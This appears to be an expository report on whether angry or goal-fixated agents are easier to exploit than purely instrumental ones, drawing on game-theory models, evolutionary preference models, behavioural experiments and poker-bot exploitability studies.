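# Are Emotional or Goal-Fixated Agents Easier to Exploit than Purely Instrumental Ones?

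## The question, and what counts as being exploited

Game theorists, psychologists and scholars of war have long disagreed about whether strong feelings or a fixed aim make an agent weaker in a conflict. Some argue that they do, because an opponent can predict and steer someone who is enraged or who would give up anything for a single goal. Others argue that such people are safer than most, because an opponent gains little by threatening them. The disagreement covers people haggling over a price, governments facing an invasion and, more recently, software agents built on language models.

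A house sale can illustrate both views. In *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, Reed and DeScioli (2017) describe a seller who receives a very low offer. His voice shakes, he demands the list price, and at the next quibble he storms out and slams the door. Reed and DeScioli think the tantrum might well get him his price, since the buyer now has reason to believe that he would rather lose the sale than take less. The economist Thomas Schelling had similarly argued that people can gain by limiting their own options. Now suppose another owner on the street is competing for the same buyers and has heard about the seller's temper. This rival moves his fence a foot over the boundary and makes a joke of it. The seller sues. His legal fees cost him more than he ever gained from his temper, and the lawsuit keeps buyers away from his house.

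### Three kinds of agent

The words "emotional" and "rational" are too loose to settle a case like this, so the definitions here start from the material payoff, meaning what an outside observer would count, such as money, territory, lives, or access to a computer system. A purely instrumental agent chooses each act only for the material payoff it expects from that point on. An emotionally driven agent's choices change with a felt state such as anger or fear, even when the material payoffs do not. A goal-fixated agent will not trade one particular goal for any amount of anything else.

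All of these agents have final goals, things they want for no further reason. The purely instrumental agent wants money or territory in this way, but it chooses each act only for its future consequences, so it drops a grudge or a promise as soon as keeping it stops serving its goals. The seller who slams the door is reacting to a past insult, which no change in his prospects can undo.

That contrast is a little too sharp for emotions. Reed and DeScioli argue that emotions involve weighing costs and benefits. For example, a starving hunter is less afraid of a poisonous snake than a well-fed hunter is. So an angry seller probably still has a price, though not the one he would have named when calm. A goal-fixated agent won't trade away its one goal for any offer, and it may be perfectly calm when it refuses.

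Anger also comes and goes. Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith (2019), in *Frustration, aggression, and anger in leader-follower games*, build this into a formula. A player's frustration is

max(0, payoff expected at the start − best payoff still within reach).

In the model, a player who expected $5 but can now get at most $2 has a frustration of 3, while one who expected $2 all along has none. Nobody is frustrated before the first move, because nothing has happened yet to disappoint them. Frustrated players become willing to pay to hurt others. In one version they target whoever is at hand, in another whoever caused the disappointment, and in a third whoever intended it. If people behave anything like this, an opponent can make them angry on purpose by raising their hopes and then disappointing them.

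An opponent can also wait for anger to pass. In *Materazzi effect and the strategic use of anger in competitive interactions* (2014), Gneezy and Imas had pairs of male students compete for $5 by squeezing a device that measured force. Between rounds, one man in each pair could assign the other up to 20 minutes of dull, unpaid work. According to Live Science's *Getting Others Mad May Be a Winning Strategy*, men who learned just before the second round that they had been assigned 20 minutes squeezed harder, but a ten-minute delay eliminated the effect. A fixation doesn't fade this way, which makes it harder to inflame and easier to plan around. People often treat the two as one, as Richard Nixon did when he described his "madman theory", which relied on the enemy believing that he was obsessed with communism and couldn't be restrained when angry.

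### Some game theory

In the technical sense, a game is a situation in which each party's outcome depends on the others' actions as well as its own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as having two or more players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy specifies in advance what a player will do at every point where he might have to choose.

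In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Whoever swerves first loses, and if neither swerves, both die. A best response is the strategy that gives a player the best outcome, given what the other does. In chicken, each driver's best response is to do the opposite of what the other does. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. Leaving aside strategies that involve choosing at random, chicken has two equilibria, and in each of them one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In *Emotions*, a textbook chapter on behavioural economics, Collins then introduces a driver who will never swerve and whose opponent knows it. The only equilibrium is now for the opponent to swerve, so the fixated driver wins. If both drivers are fixated in this way, both die.

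In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 2 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is the best response to either choice, since 3 beats 2 and 1 beats 0. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both players would do better if both cooperated.

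When players move in turn, theorists reason backwards from the last move. In Collins's example, a customer threatens to complain if a company serves him badly. Complaining is a nuisance, so after bad service he gets −1 if he complains and 1 if he doesn't. The company, which earns 2 from bad service and 1 from good, can predict that he won't carry out his threat, so it serves him badly. A threat is credible if its target has reason to expect the threatener to carry it out. Collins makes this one credible by supposing that the customer enjoys complaining, which adds 3 to his payoff from doing so and raises it from −1 to 2. He still gets only 1 from staying silent, so the company now expects him to complain about bad service and gives him good service.

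The ultimatum game has the same structure. A proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, each takes the proposed share, and if he refuses, both get nothing. Suppose the sum is $10 and the proposer must offer a whole number of dollars, at least $1. A purely instrumental responder accepts $1, because it is more than nothing, and a proposer who knows this offers $1. A responder known to refuse anything under $4 gets $4. Reed and DeScioli point out that real responders often refuse offers of less than half.

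### Whose payoff counts

Collins's customer shows why it can be hard to say who exploited whom. Suppose the company serves him badly anyway and he complains. His material payoff falls from 1 to −1, but by his own reckoning his payoff rises from 1 to 2, so whether he lost depends on which payoff we count.

Under standard game theory, the customer is right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a payoff is the player's own evaluation of an outcome, and money matters only as far as the player cares about it. On this view, two people who cooperate in an apparent prisoner's dilemma because they care about each other are playing a different game. This convention is reasonable for most purposes, but it makes it very hard to describe anyone as exploited through his anger. If the pleasure of revenge counts toward the payoff, an avenger who is provoked into retaliating has still done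 what he most wanted to do. Critics make a related complaint about game theory as a whole, that a theorist who can redescribe the payoffs afterwards can explain away any failed prediction.

We could keep the agent's own point of view and measure how much revenge is worth to him. There is good evidence that it is worth something. In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) let 111 men pay to punish a trustee who had decided how much of an investment to send back. Every 0.10 francs they spent took 0.20 francs from him. In some games the trustee would never find out about the punishment, so it could not teach him anything. The men still paid to punish him. They paid more when he had sent back nothing than when he had sent back a fair share, and more when he had made the choice himself than when a computer had made it for him.

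The value of revenge is hard to measure. When Crockett and colleagues asked the men about their motives, the men rated retribution an average of 1.75 on a five-point scale, against 3.06 for deterrence (preventing an act by making the other side expect a penalty for it). The retribution ratings bore no relation to how much hidden punishment each man had bought. People also misjudge how revenge will feel. Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert (2008), in *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge*, found that people expect to feel good after punishing an offender, but that in at least some cases they feel worse, partly because punishers keep brooding about the offender while others move on.

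Choices are also a poor guide to motive. In *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*, Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2017) compared people who had all refused unfair offers in the ultimatum game, so a proposer could not have told them apart by their refusals. Those who also punished wrongs done to others behaved generously in other games, while the rest behaved selfishly. Yamagishi and colleagues class the selfish group's refusals as spite, a willingness to accept a loss to impose one on someone else, whether or not that person did anything wrong.

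This report therefore compares agents by material payoff. An agent is exploitable if an opponent who knows its disposition (its lasting tendency to act in a certain way) can leave it with a lower material payoff than a purely instrumental agent would have had in the same position. Economists have used the same measure. The angry players in Battigalli and colleagues' model maximise a "decision utility" that mixes money with anger, but the economists judge whether anger helps or hurts by comparing only the money. *What to maximize if you must* (2007) likewise studies players whose aims are a distorted version of their actual payoffs, and uses the actual payoffs to measure how well they do. It shows that in almost every game some degree of distortion helps a player, because opponents respond to it.

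Under this definition, the purely instrumental agent can never count as exploitable, because it is the baseline. It can still do badly, as the responder who takes $1 out of $10 does, but the question is whether other agents do worse. A loss from anger is also not always exploitation. Castagnetti, Massaro and Proto (2021), in *The Influence of Anger on Strategic Cooperative Interactions*, made people angry before a repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that their profits fell. The experimenters had caused that anger. The loss would count as exploitation only if an opponent knew about the anger and could use it to cause the loss.

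Counting only material payoffs leaves out some of what agents value. A woman who spends her savings on clearing her dead brother's name has made a loss by this measure, and she would be right to find the measure too crude. Goal-fixated agents raise a worse problem, because the verdict can depend on whether the observer counts what they are fixated on as a material good. A government that gives up a trade deal to keep a shrine has lost out if shrines count for nothing, but may have done well if the land under the shrine counts as territory. Even goods that clearly count, such as lives and territory, have no common unit. Material payoffs can establish that an opponent took something from an agent, but not whether the agent ought to mind.

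### Threats, provocation and deception

An opponent can exploit an agent by making it yield to a threat, by provoking or luring it into doing something that harms it, or by deceiving it. Each method relies on a different weakness.

Threats work on agents that care about consequences, which is why the purely instrumental responder ends up with $1. Anger can make an agent resist threats, while fear can make it give in where a calculating agent would have held out. A goal-fixated agent may ignore every threat except one to its goal, but it will give up everything else it has to protect that goal.

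Provocation is an act meant to draw a reaction that serves the provoker. Gneezy and Imas took their title from the 2006 World Cup, where the Italian player Marco Materazzi insulted Zinedine Zidane's sister, Zidane head-butted him and was sent off, and Italy went on to beat France. It is not known whether Materazzi planned it. In a second experiment, 120 male students played a computerised duel, taking turns either to shoot or to step closer for a better shot. Of the men whose opponents had just given them the full 20 minutes of dull work, 70 per cent fired first, against 25 per cent of those given less. Giving an opponent the full load earned the provoker 28 cents on average in the duel but lost him $1.45 in the squeezing contest, where the angry man was stronger. The players seem to have understood the difference, since they gave the full load to 63 per cent of opponents before the duel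 and 45 per cent before the squeezing contest. However, the stakes were tiny and the players were all young men.

Deception works on any agent that acts on beliefs, including a purely instrumental one. But a deceiver who knows about an agent's feeling or fixation also has a hint about which lie to tell. Reed and DeScioli mention a student who appeals to a teacher's sympathy by claiming to have lost a paper he never wrote. Similarly, forgers who know that a collector would pay anything for one particular stamp know which stamp to fake.

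An agent can be safe from one of these and vulnerable to another. Threatening a collision won't move the driver who never swerves, but anyone who wants him dead need only leave a lorry across his lane. For a more exact example, take again the ultimatum game responder who is known to refuse anything under $4. Against a proposer who wants money he gets $4, where a purely instrumental responder would get $1. Now suppose a third party promises the proposer $7 if the responder goes home with nothing. Offering $4 would leave the proposer with only $6, so he offers $1, the responder refuses in disgust, and the proposer collects his $7. A purely instrumental responder would have taken the dollar. The habit earned the responder $3 against the first proposer and cost him $1 against the second, and the only difference was what the proposer stood to gain from a refusal.

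## Theory: when a known readiness to retaliate protects an agent

The responder who refuses anything under $4 gets $4 because the proposer knows he means it. Economists have built a theory of the emotions on cases like his, starting from Schelling's argument in the 1950s about limiting one's own options. In the 1980s Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank argued that anger limits people's options without any planning.

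*Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) studies this argument using a two-player game. Player 1 moves first and can either share, which ends the game, or grab. If she grabs, player 2 either accepts what is left or punishes her, which also lowers his own payoff.

| | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| She shares | $7 | $13 |
| She grabs and he accepts | $17 | $3 |
| She grabs and he punishes | $0 | $0 |

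Suppose player 2 is purely instrumental. After a grab, he accepts because $3 is better than nothing. Player 1 can work this out in advance, so she grabs and gets $17 instead of $7. Threatening to retaliate beforehand wouldn't help him, because the threat isn't credible.

Now suppose he is an avenger, someone who punishes a grab whatever it costs him, and player 1 knows this. Grabbing would get her nothing, so she shares, and he ends with $13 without having to punish anyone. Being known as an avenger earns him $10, even though taking revenge would cost him $3.

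### From Schelling to Frank

Schelling (1980, first published 1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, argued that being rational can be a handicap in a conflict, especially for someone who can't hide it. He had heard that patients in mental hospitals often develop, deliberately or by instinct, a carelessness about their own injuries that makes threats of discipline useless. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, had imagined a man who knocks at a door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. A calculating man would gain nothing by stabbing himself after a refusal, so to believe the threat, the householder needs some evidence that this man isn't calculating.

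Many of Schelling's examples are steps that a calm person could take on purpose, such as burning a bridge to rule out retreat. Hirshleifer proposed in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987) that feelings can commit a person in the same way, and Frank developed the idea in his 1988 book. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) explains that someone who calculated calmly would let a cheat go if punishing him wasn't worth it, but an angry person punishes him anyway. Guilt similarly keeps people honest when they would gain by cheating. Reed and DeScioli add that Frank thought natural selection had shaped rage and jealousy for this purpose.

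In *The Affections and the Passions* (1993), Hirshleifer argued that emotional people can survive in competition with selfish ones only if they end up with a higher material payoff. Enjoying their revenge is not enough. Player 2 meets this condition, with $13 against $3.

Hirshleifer also separated passions, which respond to what someone has just done, from affections, which are settled goodwill or ill will toward a particular person. Suppose player 2 has a standing hatred of player 1, so that each dollar she loses is worth *k* dollars to him. He punishes a grab if 17*k* is more than 3, or *k* is above about 0.18. So far his hatred works just like anger. But if he could also wreck the deal after she had shared, he would do so when 7*k* was more than 13, or *k* was above about 1.86. Player 1 would then get nothing whatever she did, so she would have no reason to share. Schelling had asked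 whether someone who threatens harm must also guarantee to withhold it if the other side complies, and in this game player 2 must.

The argument has two other requirements, the first of which is that the players have some common interest. Schelling pointed out that deterrence makes no sense between parties whose interests are completely opposed, and player 2's threat works only because a punishment would hurt both players. Halpern, Heller and Winter (2023) prove a version of this in *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences*. They show that players who deliberately treat some different payoffs as equal gain nothing by it in games where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

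The threat also protects the avenger only if the opponent can understand it and act on it. If player 1 is too drunk or too angry to care about the $7, she grabs, and the avenger gets nothing, while a calculating player 2 would have had $3.

### Anger and expectations

So far the avenger punishes because we assumed that he would. Battigalli and colleagues derive it from their measure of frustration, the shortfall between what a player expected and the best he can still get. When a player comes to choose, they suppose, he maximises

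own money − θ × frustration × the other player's money.

The weight θ measures how strongly his frustration turns into hostility. For a purely instrumental agent it is zero.

Suppose player 2 expected player 1 to share, and so expected $13. After a grab, the most he can get is $3, so his frustration is 10. His utility is 3 − θ × 10 × 17, or 3 − 170θ, if he accepts and 0 if he punishes. He therefore punishes if θ is greater than 3/170, or about 0.018.

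Even a mild temper is enough to reach that threshold. At a θ of 0.018 and a frustration of 10, he will pay about 18 cents to take a dollar away from player 1, which is roughly what punishment costs him ($3 to destroy $17). She would be much safer taking $12 and leaving him $8. He would be less frustrated and punishing her would cost him more, so the threshold would rise to 8/60, or about 0.13, more than seven times as high.

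The same game has a second equilibrium. Suppose player 2 expects a grab and plans to accept it. He then expects $3, and after the grab he can still get $3, so his frustration is zero. The model multiplies θ by frustration, so he accepts however large θ is. Player 1 knows this and grabs, as player 2 expected. So the same tempers and the same money at stake can lead to sharing or grabbing, depending on what player 2 expects.

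Anyone who can lower an angry agent's expectations can therefore stop him from retaliating. If player 2 has a θ of 0.05, he punishes a grab only if he had expected more than about $6.53, so player 1 can grab safely once she has lowered his expectation from $13 to $6. An employer who plans to cut a bonus might similarly let rumours of a bigger cut spread first. An excuse may also help in the version of the model where people blame only those who meant to disappoint them, because player 1 has less to fear if player 2 thinks she had no choice.

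However, the timing of a player's expectations matters. Battigalli and colleagues compare what he can still get with what he expected at the start of the game, while Dufwenberg and colleagues compare it with what he expected just before the latest move. Suppose player 2 starts out expecting $13, and player 1 then convinces him that she is going to grab. On the first account, he still punishes her because he remembers his original hopes. On the second, the bad news upsets him when he hears it, but by the time she grabs he expects nothing better, so he accepts. Which account is right probably depends on how long she waits. In Gneezy and Imas's squeezing contest, the effect of the men's anger was gone after ten minutes.

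Player 2 can also raise his own expectations by threatening to punish a grab. If player 1 believes him and he knows it, he comes to expect $13. A grab would then frustrate him enough to make him punish it, so her belief makes the threat credible. Dufwenberg and colleagues show an equilibrium in which player 1 shares after a threat and grabs after silence, and their laboratory results fit it.

Dufwenberg and colleagues prove that no equilibrium without random choices has player 1 grabbing out of anger at a threat that player 2 would carry out. She could have reason to be angry, since she had hoped for $17 and can get only $7 if the threat is real. With a θ above 7/130, or about 0.054, she would rather grab and lose her $7 than let him have $13. But if player 2 expected her to grab and himself to punish her, he would expect to end with nothing. The $3 on offer would then be a pleasant surprise,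 and he would take it. I don't find this very reassuring about real threats, because in equilibrium each side predicts the other correctly, and people who are threatening each other often get each other wrong.

The same caution applies to a more general result. Battigalli and colleagues prove that in their games with one leader and one follower, a follower who is prone to anger always gets at least as much money as one who is not. In the sharing game, an anger-prone player 2 gets $13 if he has high expectations and $3 if he doesn't, and a calculating player 2 also gets $3. This doesn't show that anger never makes anyone exploitable, because the leader in these games knows the follower's temper, and as long as nobody chooses at random, nobody gets frustrated in equilibrium. Real anger usually means that somebody has miscalculated, and if player 1 grabs because she has misjudged player 2, he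 ends up with nothing.

A goal-fixated agent's retaliation is harder to prevent. Suppose player 2 has sworn never to accept less than $5. He refuses the $3 whether he was expecting $13 or a grab, so player 1 can't avoid retaliation by lowering his expectations first. Halpern and colleagues give a milder example, a car buyer who tries to treat a price of $20,000 as no better than $22,000 in the hope of an offer near $16,000. But a fixed minimum has the drawback that if player 1 could propose any split, she would leave player 2 exactly $5.

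### When the temper doesn't show

All this assumes that player 1 knows whom she is facing. Suppose instead that she knows only that a fraction *x* of player 2s are avengers. If she grabs, she gets $17 from a calculating player 2 and nothing from an avenger, which averages 17(1 − *x*). If she shares, she gets $7 for certain. She therefore grabs whenever *x* is below 10/17, or about 59 per cent. The calculating players then get $3 each and the avengers get nothing.

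If avengers make up more than 10/17 of the population, she shares with everyone. Every player 2 then gets $13, including the calculating ones, who are safe because of the avengers but take none of their risk. So when dispositions are hidden, an avenger never does better than a calculating player, and he loses $3 whenever someone grabs from him by mistake. This isn't exploitation in the strict sense, since he loses because she doesn't know his disposition. Schelling made the same point about bargaining, where he called a commitment a needless surrender of flexibility unless the other side can see and understand it.

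Even a rough clue to player 2's type can be enough for avengers to earn more than calculating players. Suppose half of all player 2s are avengers, and player 1 judges each one's type from his face and is right 60 per cent of the time. If he looks angry, there is a 60 per cent chance that he is an avenger, which is just enough to make her share. If he looks calm, she grabs. The avengers average 0.6 × 13, or $7.80, while the calculating players average 0.4 × 13 + 0.6 × 3, or $7.00.

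Now suppose that only one player 2 in ten is an avenger. Most of the angry faces player 1 sees at that level of accuracy belong to calculating players, so she ignores them and grabs. Her glimpses would have to be right about 93 per cent of the time before she shared with anyone. The first few avengers in a calm population therefore need to be much easier to recognise than avengers in a population where they are already common. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) cites a related result by Friedman and Singh, who found that vengefulness may survive if opponents' observations are at least somewhat informative.

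People do seem to take angry faces as evidence. Reed and DeScioli describe an ultimatum game in which a responder demanded 70 per cent of a dollar and sent a short video of her face with the demand. Proposers offered her more, on average, if she looked angry than if she looked neutral. This is good evidence that proposers respond to angry expressions, but the responder was an actress whom the experimenters had trained to look angry, so the experiment also shows that someone can profit from looking angry without being angry.

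Mimicry is a serious problem for avengers. Suppose they make up 30 per cent of player 2s and always scowl, and some of the calculating players learn to scowl too. Player 1 shares with scowlers as long as more than 10/17 of them are avengers, which remains true until 30 per cent of the calculating players scowl. Up to that point, calculating players gain by learning to scowl, because those who do get $13 and those who don't get $3. Beyond it, player 1 stops sharing with scowlers, and the avengers do worst again. Heller and Mohlin credit this type of objection to Samuelson (2001). They also quote a later warning from Robson and Samuelson that a tightening of the lips or a flash of the eyes is itself a product of evolution, so a theorist can't just assume that nobody will fake it.

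### Which preferences survive

Frank's claim about natural selection needs a model in which preferences can become more or less common. Güth and Yaari pioneered this kind of model in 1992, and it is now known as the indirect evolutionary approach. In it, people's preferences determine what they do, their actions determine their material payoffs, and preferences that lead to higher payoffs become more common.

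Suppose everyone in the sharing game plays each role half the time and can see everyone else's type. If all of them are calculating, player 1 always grabs and player 2 always accepts, so each person averages (17 + 3)/2, or $10. A single avenger among them gets $17 as player 1 and $13 as player 2, an average of $15, so avengers spread. Once everyone is an avenger, player 1 always shares and each person averages (7 + 13)/2, which is $10 again. Yet nobody would gain by giving up their anger, because a calculating person in this population would average only $5, from $7 as player 1 and $3 as player 2.

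In the same line of work, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel's *What to maximize if you must* proves that some distortion of the real payoffs helps in almost every game. This gives Schelling's basic idea very broad support, but it doesn't support anger in particular, because the helpful distortion may be spite in one game and generosity in another.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) studied how the evolution of preferences depends on whether people can see each other's preferences. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) summarises their findings. When people can always or nearly always see each other's preferences, only efficient outcomes survive, meaning those with the highest total payoff. When they can never or almost never see them, self-interested behaviour survives. In the sharing game, the total is $20 whether player 1 shares or grabs, as long as player 2 doesn't punish,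 so efficiency favours neither choice. But each punishment destroys $20, so when people can see each other's tempers, anger can last only if they hardly ever have to act on it.

In these models, the theorist decides how visible preferences are. Heller and Mohlin let the ability to deceive evolve along with preferences. Each person in their model has preferences and a level of cleverness, and cleverness takes resources to maintain. When a cleverer person meets a less clever one, she has some chance of deceiving him. If she succeeds, she sees his preferences perfectly and can make him believe anything about what she will do. If she fails, they see each other's preferences.

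Heller and Mohlin find that, under fairly mild conditions, an efficient outcome is stable only if the gain from breaking it is smaller than the "effective cost of deception". This is the cost of extra cleverness divided by the probability that it fools the least clever opponent, at whichever level of cleverness makes that ratio lowest. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 2 each and a lone defector gets 3, the gain from breaking cooperation is 1. If cleverness at that level works half the time, cooperation collapses when it costs 0.2 (an effective cost of 0.4) but is stable when it costs 0.8 (an effective cost of 1.6). A similar comparison applies to the calculating player who learns to scowl like an avenger. He gains $10 each time player 1 believes him, so an avenger's scowl stays informative only if a successful imitation costs more than that. I doubt that it often does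 among strangers, but old friends and close neighbours are probably much harder to fool.

An opponent can learn whom she is facing through repeated dealings. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) simulated pairs of players who gradually adjusted their strategies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When both players accepted only changes that raised their own payoff, about 6 per cent of pairs ended up cooperating. The researchers then replaced one player with a learner who tried to raise the pair's total payoff when the two were doing about equally well, and to narrow the gap when they weren't. Most pairs then cooperated, although the other player was as selfish as before. This learner loosely resembles a mild avenger, because it would accept a loss to stop the other player from getting too far ahead.

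Such learners could invade a selfish population, but only if people changed how they learned much more slowly than they changed their strategies. If both changed at a similar speed, selfish learning won. Such a disposition pays off only after the opponent has had time to adapt to it. Repeated dealings also let calculating agents build a reputation for retaliating, so emotional agents aren't the only ones who benefit from repetition.

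A known avenger can also lose partners when people can choose whom to deal with. Player 1 gets $17 from a calculating partner and only $7 from a known avenger, so she will avoid the avenger if calculating partners are available. People whose income depends on attracting partners, such as shopkeepers or house sellers, may therefore lose more business through their temper than it saves them.

Wang and Wu show that choosing partners can still protect some people who aren't purely selfish. When people can see each other's types, those who put joint efficiency first and their own payoff second do well, because they can leave a partner who gives them a bad deal and find one another. This may fail when types are hidden. The people who still prosper then are "parochial", meaning that they care only about dealings with their own kind and maximise the joint payoff in those dealings. Frank made a related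 argument in 1987, that commitment benefits people who can recognise others who share it. But these arguments apply to people who can choose their partners, and the target of a threat usually hasn't chosen the person making it, just as a country can't move away from a neighbour that threatens to invade.

### Two avengers

In the sharing game, the avenger faces an opponent who can give way and is sensible enough to do so. The game of chicken shows what happens when he meets someone like himself. Suppose two drivers get $10 each if both swerve. If only one swerves, he gets $3 and the other gets $17. If neither swerves, both get nothing. A driver who never swerves gets $17 if his opponent is calculating and knows he won't swerve, but he gets nothing if his opponent never swerves either.

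If two such drivers meet, both get nothing, whereas a calculating driver in either seat would have swerved and kept $3. Each driver's disposition loses him that money without benefiting the other driver.

Drivers like this can still become common. Suppose they make up a fraction *x* of the population and everyone can recognise them. When two calculating drivers meet, one swerves and the other doesn't, and each is equally likely to be the one who swerves, so they average $10. A driver who never swerves then averages 17(1 − *x*), and a calculating driver averages 3*x* + 10(1 − *x*). The stubborn drivers do better until they make up 70 per cent of the population. At that point, 49 per cent of meetings end in a crash and everyone averages $5.10, about half of what they would get if all of them were calculating. In the sharing game, by contrast, nobody was poorer even when everyone was prone to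 anger.

Schelling saw the same danger in bargaining. He imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind a person absolutely, so that whoever first names a price with those words gets it. But if a buyer and a seller bargain by letter, the buyer might use those words to commit to $16,000 while the seller's letter, committing to $19,000 in the same way, is already in the post. There is then no sale, although each would have preferred the other's price to no deal. The letter writers might have avoided this if each had known in time what the other was doing, whereas two drivers who both refuse to swerve can crash even if they know everything about each other.

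## Theory: how a predictable motive is used against its holder

In the sharing game, an avenger's threat works because punishment would hurt both players. Punishment can't hurt both players in a zero-sum game, where one side's loss is always the other's gain. An opponent who knows what a player will do in such a game can only use that knowledge against him.

### Games where one side's gain is the other's loss

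Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors and the loser of each round pays the winner $1. A player who throws rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who knows his strategy. Now suppose he is fond of rock, and throws it half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each. An opponent who notices can throw paper every time. Paper beats rock in half the rounds, ties in a quarter and loses to scissors in a quarter, so he loses an average of 25 cents a round.

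No other habit would have earned him a profit against an opponent who knew about it. This follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, state in roughly this form:

max over σ of (min over τ of u(σ, τ)) = min over τ of (max over σ of u(σ, τ))

σ is the player's strategy, τ is his opponent's, and u is the player's average payoff. The left-hand side is the most a player can secure when his opponent knows his strategy and picks the reply that hurts him most. The right-hand side is what he gets when he knows his opponent's strategy and the opponent has chosen it to keep his payoff as low as possible. The two sides are equal, and theorists call this amount the value of the game, which is zero in rock-paper-scissors.

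A disposition amounts to one particular strategy σ. Against an opponent who knows σ and replies well, it can earn at most the value of the game, which a purely instrumental player can secure anyway. So in a zero-sum game a known temper can't leave its owner better off, though it may do him no harm. This fits Halpern and colleagues' result about players who ignore some differences in payoff.

However, exploiting the rock-lover is risky. An opponent who always throws paper is predictable too, and anyone who throws scissors takes $1 a round from him, compared with the $0.25 he was winning. He could limit the risk by throwing paper in a fraction *q* of rounds and mixing evenly in the rest. He then wins an average of 0.25*q* a round from the rock-lover, but loses an average of *q* a round to someone who always throws scissors. The loss is four times the gain for every *q*, so he should do this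 only if he is more than 80 per cent sure that he is facing a real rock-lover and not someone setting a trap.

While the opponent is still mixing evenly, a pretender who throws rock half the time breaks even on average. Once the opponent has switched to paper, every throw of scissors wins $1. The opponent can avoid this trap by always mixing evenly, but then gives up the chance to exploit a predictable player. *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024) points out that mixing evenly earns nothing on average even against someone who throws rock every time, whereas paper would win every round.

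*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) showed that a player can exploit an opponent without taking this kind of risk, which Ganzfried and Sandholm had once conjectured was impossible. As Jeary and Turrini explain it, the method relies on "gifts", which are moves by the opponent that lose money even against equilibrium play. The exploiter keeps count of what he has gained from gifts and risks no more than that amount on a less cautious strategy. Even if the opponent has set a trap, the exploiter still expects to end with at least the value of the game.

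The player who favors rock makes no gifts, because every throw breaks even on average against an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors equally often. If the rules added a fourth throw that lost to all the others, a player who used it in a rage would lose $1 to his opponent, who could then safely risk that dollar on exploiting his other habits. An angry player is therefore safest to exploit when anger leads him to make moves that would be bad against almost any opponent.

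### Exploiting a reaction

Unlike the rock-lover, whose habit is fixed, an angry player reacts to what has just happened. In *Winning Without Observing Payoffs*, Blum and Dutz (2024) studied players whose reactions follow a rule. One type always plays whatever would have beaten the opponent's last move. Another repeats a move that has just won and switches after a loss, and some evidence suggests that people play rock-paper-scissors roughly this way. Each player faces an exploiter who knows the player's reaction rule but doesn't know the rules of the game and never finds out who won a round.

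An exploiter can use a simple method against a player who always plays the move that beats the exploiter's last one. He throws rock, paper and scissors in turn and watches the replies. The other player answers rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock, so the exploiter learns which move beats which. If he throws rock in the fourth round, he can expect paper in the fifth, so he throws scissors. That draws rock, so he throws paper next. He wins every round from the fifth onward. In a game with *n* possible moves, he needs *n* + 1 rounds before he starts winning.

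The exploiter needs to know both what the other player will do next and what beats it. In an example from Blum and Dutz, a player who predicts every move correctly but is mistaken about the game loses two rounds out of three and ties the third. Similarly, an office bully may know exactly how to make a colleague shout without realising that the colleague gets what he wants by shouting.

Players who follow a rule without exception are much easier to beat than real people, but people also seem to pick up on each other's habits. In *Recursive Adversarial Reasoning in the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game*, Brockbank and Vul had pairs of people play 300 rounds and found strong evidence that players exploited their opponents' patterns.

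### Poker

Poker programs give more exact figures for how much a player can lose through a known habit. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) defines the exploitability of a strategy as the value of the game minus what the strategy earns against the opponent who does best against it. Against a highly skilled opponent, a purely instrumental player would earn the value of the game, so exploitability is how much less a player earns than a purely instrumental one would.

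They used two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes and measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750. One of their programs, A60, could lose more than 2,000 against the strongest possible opponent, so it would have done better against that opponent by folding every hand. To exploit a program, they typically watched it play 5 million hands, built a model of it, and computed the best reply to the model in a simplified version of the game.

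| Strategy used against A60 | Won from A60 | Worst result against the other programs |
|---|---|---|
| Near-equilibrium play | 93 | 0 |
| Compromise | 582 | −45 |
| Best reply to the model of A60 | 2,170 | −701 |

The best reply to A60 won a huge amount from A60 but lost to all seven of the other programs. The best replies to six of those programs also lost to A60, even though A60 was a weak player. To compute the compromise in the table, Johanson and colleagues assumed that the opponent would follow the model with probability *p* and otherwise do whatever hurt the compromise most. They chose *p* so that the compromise could lose at most about 100. It won a little over a quarter as much from A60 as the best reply did.

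An agent with a slight temper is harder to exploit than one with a bad temper. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) studied opponents in Leduc hold'em, a much smaller version of poker, who stray slightly from equilibrium play at many points in the game, as people often do. A cautious method that waited for proof of a profit never exploited any of the 12 opponents of this kind. A bolder method, which immediately played the best reply to its estimate of the opponent's strategy, lost 0.66 chips a hand to one of them. Li and Huang's own method calculates the most that each planned strategy could lose to any opponent, and rejects the strategy if that loss exceeds a set limit. Over a wider group of 24 opponents, it eventually gained 6.2 times as much as the cautious method.

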